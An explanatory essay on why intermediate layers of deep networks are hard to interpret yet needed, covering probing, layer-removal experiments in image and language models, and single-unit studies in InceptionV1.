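# Why the intermediate layers of deep networks are hard to read and still needed

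## What an intermediate layer is and what reading one would mean

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the label "cat" or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are its intermediate layers. Researchers also call them hidden layers, although anyone who runs the network can print out their values. It is harder to establish what the values stand for, because nobody chose their meanings. Researchers try to work this out in interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute internally.

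### Units, layers and training

The smallest piece of a network is the unit, also called a neuron or, in image networks, a channel. It is a function that takes in several numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. For example, a unit with no bias that receives two neighbouring pixels with weights +1 and −1 is a crude detector of one kind of edge. It outputs 0.8 when the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and 0 when the two match.

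A layer is a group of units that work side by side, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. A layer's activation is the list of values its units take on one input. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) treats the input the same way. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels is one point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, and training a cat detector means finding the boundary around the region where the cat pictures lie.

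Training sets the weights and biases, which start out random. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure from which current methods descend. The network receives an input whose correct output is known, and the procedure compares the output y that it produces with the desired output d. The total error is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

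where the sum runs over all output units and all training cases. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer from the top, to find how E would change if each weight w rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this until the error is small. Networks today often use other error measures and more elaborate steps, but the principle is the same.

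The sum in E covers only output units. It has no term for an intermediate unit, whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task", as Rumelhart and colleagues put it. For each case, the backward pass computes whether a higher or lower value of each intermediate unit would have reduced the error, but it doesn't give the unit a target value or a label. One can even swap two units within a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output for any input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that in general "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The survey also describes an exception, concept bottleneck models, which force the computation through a layer whose units stand for concepts that people defined beforehand. These models often lose some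 accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something the task needs.

Intermediate units can still have recognizable meanings. One of the 1986 networks learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, it had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or generation. After training, one of the six units in the first intermediate layer for people mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network had trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. But it was tiny, and the researchers had shrunk every weight slightly at each training step to make the result easier to interpret. Only observation can show whether the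 units in larger networks are as easy to interpret.

### The residual stream

In the plain design above, each layer sees only what the layer before it produced. Residual networks, which are common in image recognition, and transformers, the design behind most language models, work differently: each block of layers adds its output to a running vector. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector h₀. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for what the first three blocks compute, the vector after the third is

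h₃ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂)

Within a block, a component called attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a small layered network then processes each vector separately. The formula follows one token and leaves out what attention brings in from the others. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but keeps whatever one block adds available to all later blocks, unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers often use "layer 20" of a language model to mean the residual stream after the twentieth block.

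Although the formula is a sum, removing f₁ would do more than subtract one term. It would also change h₁, so the second block would receive a different input and produce a different output, and so would the third. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, makes this point to correct a common way of speaking. The vector is a plain sum of the blocks' outputs, but the blocks are non-linear, so the sum alone doesn't show how a change in the middle will affect the end, and experimenters have to measure the effect.

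### An imagined cat detector

The later arguments use a small invented network whose input is the pixels of a photograph. Its first layer detects edges, and its second layer combines them into two features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that later layers can use. The unit e is 1 if the picture shows pointy ears and 0 if not, and the unit w does the same for whiskers. The network outputs "cat" if e + w exceeds 1.5, which happens in only one of the four possible cases, when both units are 1.

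| Pointy ears (e) | Whiskers (w) | e + w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no cat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no cat |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no cat |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | cat |

If we delete the ear feature by holding e at 0, the sum is just w, which never exceeds 1, so the network detects no cat in any photograph. Deleting the whisker feature has the same effect, because e never exceeds 1 either. An experiment that removes or overwrites part of a trained network and measures the change in its behaviour is called an ablation. The result depends on the value used for overwriting. If e were held at 1 instead of 0, the network would still find every cat with visible whiskers, but it would also label seals as cats.

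This picture is simplified for teaching, and real networks may differ from it. Their units take graded values and need not correspond to ears. The detector in Quanta Magazine's guide has no intermediate step, only a boundary in pixel space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that an image network called InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, which is close to the picture here. They also wrote that researchers disagreed on whether networks contain meaningful features of this kind, and that sceptics thought networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns. InceptionV1 also contained a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

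### Readable, decodable, used, necessary

Saying that a layer "represents whiskers" can mean four different things. Whiskers are *readable* if a person can tell whether they are present by looking at the units themselves. They are *decodable* if a trained decoder, usually a probe (a small classifier trained only for this purpose), can predict their presence from the activation. They are *used* if changing the represented property changes what the network does. They are *necessary* if the network fails without them. All four claims hold for the detector above, but small changes to it can make some of them false while others remain true.

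Suppose the second layer stores a = e + w and b = e − w instead of e and w, and the output is "cat" if a exceeds 1.5. The network gives the same answers as before. But a is 1 for a picture with only ears and for one with only whiskers, and b is 0 when both features are present and when both are absent. Neither unit alone is always enough to tell whether there are whiskers, so whiskers are no longer readable, but they are still perfectly decodable because (a − b)/2 equals w. A weighted combination of units like this one is a direction in the layer's space. Real layers may store more features than they have units by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

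The altered network also contains decodable information that it does not use. Unit b distinguishes ears without whiskers from whiskers without ears, but the output does not depend on b, so deleting it leaves the output unchanged.

In real networks, too, a probe can find information that does not determine the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a sentence, with networks whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at cases where a language model had answered wrongly, and trained a probe to find the right answer in the model's last layer. In one setting the probe succeeded 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

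A network can also use an activation from which a linear probe recovers the answer only weakly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counted black shapes on a grid without error. They copied the activation at one shape's position from a picture with two shapes into the run on a picture with one. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe recovered the count only weakly from such positions. In the last layers the probe was right more than 90% of the time, but copying had no effect. Their preliminary explanation is that the network collects its answer at a separate summary position, which has stopped taking in information from the shapes by the last layers. The result comes from one network and artificial pictures. It also does not show that the middle layers hold an exact count, because when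 the researchers copied a rectangle's activation from a picture of three shapes into a run on the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 and never to 3.

Whether a property is decodable also depends on the decoder. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no layer can carry more information about a property than the input does. If whiskers are visible in a photograph, a powerful enough decoder can find them in the raw pixels. A successful probe on a later layer therefore shows at best that the layer holds information about whiskers in a form that a simple decoder can extract, not that the network added any.

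A network can use a property that isn't necessary. Suppose the detector has a third feature, slit-shaped pupils, and outputs "cat" when any two of the three are present. It uses the ear feature to recognize a whiskered cat with its eyes shut, because the pupils are hidden. Without the ear feature, it would still recognize every cat that shows both whiskers and pupils.

Some authors define "feature" more strictly than others. Barez and colleagues use the word only for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and affects the related behaviour, so by their definition a property that is merely decodable does not qualify.

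### Three senses of "necessary"

Saying that a network fails without a part can mean more than one thing. The weakest meaning is that the trained network fails immediately when someone removes the part. An ablation is enough to show that the ears in the original detector are necessary in this sense.

A stronger claim is that the network still fails after brief retraining without the part. This claim is weak for the ears, because with e fixed at 0, retraining can lower the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, and the network will output "cat" whenever it finds whiskers. That is correct in three of the four cases in the table, and the exception, whiskers without pointy ears, may be rare in the photographs. Retraining might also change the earlier layers so that they detect pupils instead. Much of the damage from removing a part can therefore come from the remaining parts still being adjusted to work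 with it.

The strongest claim is that no network could do the task without representing the property. No experiment on a single network can establish this; it takes an argument about all networks of some kind. In the book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams discuss a task for which such an argument exists, though it shows only that an intermediate layer is needed. The task is to decide whether a row of pixels, each on or off, is symmetrical about its middle. With two pixels, 00 and 11 are symmetrical and 01 and 10 are not. Suppose a single output unit is connected directly to the pixels with weights p and q, and its weighted input must exceed a threshold T for the symmetrical patterns only. The symmetrical patterns require 0 > T and p + q > T, so p + q > 2T. The other two require p ≤ T and q ≤ T, so p + q ≤ 2T. No weights satisfy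 both. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also suggest a more general reason, which is that networks without hidden units tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs. The rows 010010 and 010011 differ in only one pixel but need opposite answers.

An intermediate layer makes it easy to detect whether a row of pixels is symmetrical. For rows of six pixels, training found a solution with two intermediate units. Each unit gives mirror-image pixels weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancel to zero and both units stay off. Any other row turns one of them on, and that unit suppresses the output. A different network could compare the three mirror pairs one at a time, using six intermediate units. Every network of this type needs an intermediate layer for the task, but it doesn't have to compute the same quantities as the trained network did. Showing that every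 cat detector must represent whiskers would likewise take a proof that covers all possible detectors, and one working detector that used only fur and eyes would refute the claim.

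## What happens when whole layers are removed

The most direct way to find out whether a trained network needs an intermediate layer is to disable the layer and run the network again. In a plain network, this usually destroys its accuracy. Residual networks and transformers often work almost as well after losing a single layer from the middle. But they fail when they lose many layers, and on problems that take many steps, they can fail after losing one or two.

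### Ways to disable a layer

Researchers can disable a layer in several ways, which test different things. In residual networks and transformers, the "layer" they disable is usually a whole block.

| Operation | What the later layers receive | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Zeros in place of the layer's output | Whether they need the output at all |
| Mean replacement | The layer's average output over many inputs | Whether differences between inputs matter |
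| Resampling | The layer's output on some other input | Whether information about this input matters |
| Skipping | The layer's own input, unchanged | Whether the layer's processing matters |
| Swapping | The result of running two neighbouring layers in reverse order | Whether the order matters |
| Resetting | The output of the layer with its weights from before training | Whether the layer's training matters |
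| Randomising | The output of the layer with newly drawn random weights | Whether the other layers depend on its particular weights |

Zeroing a block's output in a residual network is the same as skipping the block, because the block then adds nothing to the running vector. In a plain network, zeroing a layer's output leaves the next layer with no information about the input.

Replacing removed outputs with zeros can give a different result from replacing them with their averages. Suppose the cat detector has an extra unit c that outputs 5 for every photograph, and the network outputs "cat" when e + w + c exceeds 6.5. With c set to 0, the network would never output "cat", even though c contains no information about the photograph. Replacing c with its average would change nothing. An average can also be unrealistic. The ear unit e is always 0 or 1, but its average might be 0.3. Resampling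 avoids this by using the unit's value from another photograph. The result then depends on the photograph chosen, so experimenters repeat the test with many.

### Why a residual network works without one of its blocks

If h(l) is the running vector after block l, and f is what the next block computes from it, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Skipping the block removes f and leaves h(l+1) = h(l). This vector has the right length for the next block, and everything the earlier blocks added is still in its usual place. Only f(h(l)) is missing, so if it is small compared with h(l), the next block receives nearly its normal input. A plain layer, by contrast, computes h(l+1) = f(h(l)), so removing f removes the layer's whole output. Skipping the second layer of the cat detector would connect the output directly to the edge detectors, and adding up edges does not reveal whether a photograph shows a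 cat.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a plain 15-layer VGG network and a residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then deleted one layer or block at a time, without retraining. Deleting any layer reduced the VGG network to guessing, but deleting most blocks of the residual network made no noticeable difference. The error rose modestly when the deleted block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. A 66-block residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results.

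Their explanation starts from writing the blocks out in full. Two blocks give

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the end by four paths: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block closes only the half that run through it. The VGG network has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues compared the residual network to an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble gets worse gradually as it loses members, and so did the residual network as they deleted more blocks. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, its error rate was only around 20%, although just one path in 1,024 remained (the paper's figure, roughly one in a million, looks like a mistake). Shuffling the blocks also raised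 the error gradually.

Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. Because the blocks are non-linear, the second block's output does not split into one part for each path. Counting paths explains why a usable vector remains after a deletion, but only the experiment shows how well the later blocks can use that vector.

### Layers that work with untrained weights

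Deleting a layer removes both its computation and whatever it learned. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, separated the two by replacing one layer's weights in a trained image network with weights that contained nothing learned from data. In one test, they returned the layer to its random starting weights, saved before training, while the other layers kept their trained weights. In another, they gave the layer fresh random weights, drawn in the same way as the original ones.

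In a small plain network trained to recognize handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with fresh random ones reduced the network to guessing. Resetting the first layer to its original starting weights also did serious damage, but resetting any later layer did little.

The likely reason is that an untrained layer still mixes its inputs in a fixed way. The layers after it can learn to work with that particular mixture, so a different random mixture is useless to them. The network therefore needs these later layers as stages in the computation, but hardly needs what training changed in them. How far training had moved a layer's weights did not reliably predict how much damage the reset would do.

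Zhang and colleagues call a layer "critical" if resetting or randomising it clearly damages performance, and "ambient" if it does not. Whether a layer was critical depended on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. Wider networks had more ambient layers. In ResNet18, a small residual network, many blocks that were ambient on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet, a harder task. In residual networks, blocks that were ambient when reset were generally also ambient when given fresh random weights, perhaps because the running vector is large compared with what such a block adds to it.

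### Single layers in language models

Transformers have the same kind of running vector, so they should lose little when a single layer is removed. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion test of Veit and colleagues on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused an almost imperceptible rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

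Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models had 12 to 48 layers, which is small by current standards. When run on a million tokens of text without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic and left the model spreading its probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in the Pythia models. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the same range and reports that the early and final layers were the most sensitive.

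Swapping two layers in the middle of the models did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations can run in either order. The result also suggests that the middle layers contribute something.

The first layer is different because it prepares the input for all the others. In the Pythia models, part of this layer processes each token without context, so Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without it, the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

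### Removing several layers together

A network can often work without any one of several layers, but not without all of them at once. For example, a cat detector that needs any two of ears, whiskers and pupils still works if it loses one of the three, but can't detect cats if it loses two.

When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of their image networks together, the networks generally performed badly. By choosing the layers carefully, for example every other one, they could reset up to about half.

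They also trained networks from scratch without most of the residual blocks to test whether the task needs them at all. CIFAR-10, the easier task, hardly did: the error of a 152-layer network rose from 8.5 to 9.2%. On ImageNet, the error was 41.5% for a network trained without any of these blocks, compared with 31.7% for the full network. Resetting a single block after training did not reveal this need, since it raised the error to only 32.4% on average.

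In language models, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole runs of consecutive layers. Their models had 32 to 80 layers. To choose a run, they compared the vector x that enters it with the vector y that leaves it, using the angle between them:

d = (1/π) arccos(x·y / (|x| |y|))

Here x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x| is the length of x. The distance d is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues deleted the run of layers with the smallest d, because the following layer would then receive a vector close to its usual one. The smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, though the last layer changed the vector a great deal. After the deletion, the researchers "healed" the model with a little further training on web text.

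On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, the models' accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to 25%, the level of guessing. The widely repeated finding that up to half of the layers can be removed comes from the Llama-2 models, whose accuracy fell after 45 to 55% of the layers were removed. The drop came at 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and only 20% for the Qwen models.

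The missing layers had contributed to prediction even in the range where removing them hardly changed MMLU accuracy. Even after healing, the models' error in predicting the next token of ordinary text rose steadily with the number of missing layers, including in that range, and showed no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

Healing also showed that much of the damage came from a poor fit between the remaining parts. When Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers apart from the last, MMLU accuracy quickly fell to near guessing. After healing, the same models did about as well as those whose layers they had chosen by distance. They conclude that the brief training repaired the join and did not teach the model new knowledge. In the terms of the previous section, these layers were necessary for the model as it stood, but brief retraining made them unnecessary for MMLU.

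### Tasks that take many steps

Multiple-choice questions are a lenient test. In experiments by Gromov and colleagues, any amount of pruning lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Removing a single layer can greatly reduce a model's accuracy in mathematics. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and three further-trained versions of each, zeroing one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems dropped sharply without layer 23 in the Qwen models and without layer 15 or 18 in most of the Llama models. The same layers mattered before and after the further training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer stood out, and the largest losses were 10 to 30%.

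The paper reports losses in mathematics of 60 to 80% "from the baseline". This wording suggests a share of the original accuracy, so a model that solved 75% of the problems would then solve 15 to 30%. However, the paper plots the results without giving exact values, and it does not specify whether it means per cent or percentage points.

The models without a critical layer still wrote fluently. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The answer is 5. Without layer 23, the Qwen model correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute, but then gave 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and ended with 30 hours. Without layer 15, the Llama model gave 20 ÷ 8 as 4 and ended with 96 hours.

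The scoring method can hide this kind of damage. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. Under likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. Removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses under generation scoring, where the model has to write out its answer. When Qwen3-8B had to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy sharply, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points.

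Long chains of reasoning are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to a few layers from two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU declined slowly as it lost layers. But its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning, collapsed after it lost a single layer and was near zero once 10% were gone.

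Wang and colleagues also varied how much the models could write before answering, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Intact models do better when they can write more. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still improved in most cases, but with two or three missing its accuracy was much lower and levelled off, so the result for this model is firmer for two or more layers. The s1.1-7B model was already much worse with one layer missing, and often got stuck. In one solution it kept repeating the same correct statement about divisibility and never reached an answer.

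Further training on up to 10,000 worked examples helped, but the models remained far below their original performance, and the gap widened as their answers got longer. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that retraining on a much larger scale would restore the models' performance.

One possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a damaged model had a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruined the answer, it would get 99% of one-step answers right but only about 13% of 200-step answers. Gromov and colleagues found some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the losses. When Llama-2-70B reasoned in writing before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy still stayed roughly flat over a long range of layer removal. They suggest that the deeper layers matter for the kind of computation that reasoning needs, and that the length of the answer matters less. Song and colleagues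 found losses in written MMLU answers with much smaller models, so the explanation may differ between models.

Removing just one middle layer from a language model often has little effect on short predictions. But the model needs to keep a large share of these layers, and it may need particular ones for demanding tasks.

### Later layers may compensate

The damage measured in these experiments may be a poor guide to what a layer does in the intact network, partly because later layers can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the final score of the top answer, with all other layers held fixed.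 The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the change affect all later layers. They ablated layers by resampling, which replaces a layer's output with outputs from other prompts, 15 in this case.

The researchers had expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because this should also disturb the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 caused the attention part of layer 20 to contribute more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For instance, if a layer adds 2 points to the score of "baseball", ablating it would lower the score by only 0.6 points.

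An earlier suggestion was that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network and so favor robustness.

Corrections between neighbouring layers may explain some of the missing damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even in an intact model. They compared the additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. When the researchers changed the strength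 of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction. If a layer adds 5 to some quantity and the next layer subtracts 2 in response, removing the first layer also removes the correction, so the quantity falls by only 3 even though no other layer compensates.

Ablation remains informative even though later layers can compensate for a removed one. Past layer 13 of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, compensation was partial on average, so the ablations still had an effect. Compensation also does not distort a test of whether the model can do without a layer, because the model can do without it if later layers fill in. To learn what the layer contributes in the intact model, experimenters can measure its direct effect as well. They cannot conclude from a small total effect that a layer is unimportant or unused, and McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important parts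 may be the more robust ones.

### Activations outside the usual range

Ablation can also exaggerate a layer's importance. Later layers have trained only on activations from the intact network. If they receive very different values, they may fail for that reason alone, even if the missing layer held nothing they needed. The constant unit c in the cat detector is a simple example.

This objection applies only when removing a layer damages the network. If the network still works with activations that never occurred in training, the fact that they are unfamiliar gives no reason to doubt that it can do without the layer. The objection therefore does not weaken the findings that many single layers are dispensable, but the "critical" layers need more checking.

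Experimenters can check in two ways whether the damage from removing a layer comes from the unfamiliar values that later layers then receive. They can replace the layer's output with values it really produces, as McGrath and colleagues did by resampling. These values may still clash with the rest of the running vector, and the results varied considerably from one replacement to another. Experimenters can also retrain the model briefly so that the later layers adjust. Gromov and colleagues did this, calling it healing, and the MMLU accuracy they recovered had been lost because the remaining layers fitted together poorly. The loss of long reasoning that Wang and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because it remained after training on thousands of examples. Nepal and colleagues used neither check on their single-layer results, which come from zeroing alone, so some of the damage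 in mathematics could be due to unfamiliar values.

### A necessary part need not have the function it seems to have

Even when removing a part does real damage, the damage is easy to misread. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to a computer chip, whose workings engineers understand completely. They disabled one transistor, a tiny electronic switch, at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game from starting. Some of the remaining transistors were needed for only one game. But the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specific to a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading",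 since it suggests that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

It would be the same mistake to assume that the "critical layers" for mathematics do the mathematical reasoning. Layer 23 of the Qwen model might do something quite general that mathematics problems need and trivia questions don't. The two wrong answers about Joy's reading would fit this, since both follow a sensible plan but get the arithmetic wrong. Two examples are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a layer needed for mathematics problems doesn't necessarily do the reasoning.

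In the chip experiment, ablation correctly showed that the game did not start without that transistor. The mistake would be to conclude that the transistor's function is to start that game. Testing more tasks makes this mistake less likely, because a proposed function then has to explain which tasks fail and which still work. For example, Song and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B depended almost entirely on its first few layers to look up a value in a list, but also depended on deeper layers to solve mathematics problems.

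Experimenters can also disable smaller parts. Nepal and colleagues found that the damage from removing layer 18 of the Llama model came almost entirely from losing the small layered network inside that layer, and that removing the layer's attention had little effect. Song and colleagues traced the importance of layer 35 in Qwen3-8B to a few of its 32 attention heads, the parallel components that make up attention. Other researchers remove single units or erase one chosen property. Removing a whole layer takes away everything it represents at once, so researchers cannot tell from the loss of accuracy which of those things the network needed.

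## What single units respond to, and whether the readable ones matter

Some units in real image networks are nearly as easy to read as the imagined cat detector's units for pointy ears and whiskers. Others respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and a large share have no known short description. Removing one readable unit from a trained network usually leaves its overall accuracy almost unchanged, but can sharply reduce its accuracy on particular kinds of picture. Even so, networks can learn the same tasks with much less selective units.

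### A unit that responds to cat faces

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network without labels on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and found a unit that responded to cats. The network had to rebuild each frame from its intermediate activations, and a penalty kept those activations sparse.

The researchers then used each unit as a cat detector, labeling a picture "cat" if the unit's activation exceeded a threshold. They tried 20 thresholds per unit on 28,409 pictures, 10,000 of which showed cat faces, and kept the best result. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly (a table in the paper also gives 74.6%). Labeling every picture "no cat" would score 64.8%, and the best unit in the same network before training scored 66.0%.

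The trained cat unit is a much weaker detector than e or w. It gets 25.2% of the pictures wrong, compared with 35.2% for always answering "no cat", a reduction of little more than a quarter. A unit for human faces did better, at 81.7% correct. When Le and colleagues removed the training pictures in which a standard program found a face, the best face unit was only 72.5% correct. Much of the face unit's selectivity therefore came from seeing faces in training. Le and colleagues did not disable the cat unit, so their results show that cat faces were partly readable from it, but not whether the network used it.

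### How to find out what a unit responds to

In the most thorough study of single units, Olah and colleagues combined several methods to find out what the units in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, respond to. The network was trained with labels on ImageNet, where about a hundred of the classes are dog breeds. In a convolutional network like this one, a unit is a whole channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the picture and outputs a map of values.

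The simplest way to find what a unit responds to is to search a large collection for the pictures that activate it most, which researchers call dataset examples. These show how the unit behaves on real input, and can reveal that it responds to more than one kind of thing. But many properties occur together in real pictures. Olah's lecture slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give the example of unit 4b:409, whose top pictures show dog heads. A unit that responds to snouts, or to the kind of fur that grows only on heads, could have the same top pictures.

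Feature visualisation can help to separate such possibilities. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels x step by step to raise the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Researchers usually also shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps, because otherwise the result tends to look like noise. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and colleagues regard the method as causal evidence. For unit 4b:409 it produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which supports the dog-head reading.

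A third method is to read the weights that connect a unit to the layer before. An earlier unit raises the later one's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The weights are informative only if we already know what the earlier units respond to. Olah and colleagues applied this method to a family of units in layer mixed3b, each of which responds to curves of about 60 pixels in radius at one orientation. Each unit has strong positive weights from earlier detectors of small curves, laid out along the path of the larger curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The weights show how the unit computes its response to any input, whereas dataset examples and visualisations cover only a few inputs.

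In other checks, the team showed the curve detectors artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped responding and the next in the family became active. They also wrote a short program to set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers by hand, which produced curve detectors that behaved much like the trained ones. Few other units have been checked this thoroughly, but Olah and colleagues still allow that something else might activate these units on rare occasions, and they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

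### Whiskers, dog heads and cars in InceptionV1

Unit 372 in layer mixed3b looks like a real but partial version of the whisker unit w. An automatic comparison with a list of concepts matches it best with "cat", but closer inspection suggests that it detects whiskers pointing to the left. The label is understandable, since whiskers usually appear with cats, but anyone who trusted it would conclude that the network had already recognised a cat when it had detected only one of the cat's features.

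The dog-head detectors are more elaborate than the imagined network, which adds two features and applies a threshold. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads that face left and heads that face right. Each group suppresses the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. The units for a head with a neck have weights that favour a head on the correct side, although counting eyes, snouts and patches of fur in any arrangement would have been simpler. Olah reports that deleting the right-facing head-and-neck unit made the network misclassify animals that faced right. The slides give no figures, but the result suggests that the network used the unit as its appearance implied.

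Other units are harder to read. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e, mentioned earlier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns, which counts against the idea that the unit detects some subtle property they share, such as a pair of shiny round objects. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. When this one is active, a reader can't tell from its value alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

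Olah and colleagues found a readable unit whose information passes to polysemantic units in the next layer. The readable unit, in layer mixed4c, detects cars by their windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers suspect that sharing units saves space, an idea that is part of the theory of superposition.

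Polysemantic units also make the weights hard to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight might link wheels with cars and also raise the response to dogs whenever a wheel appears. The weight alone doesn't show which effect matters.

Many units in mixed3b also have no short description. They respond to patterns more complex than edges or colours but not yet specific to an object. Some seem to be early detectors of animal body parts but also respond to many other things.

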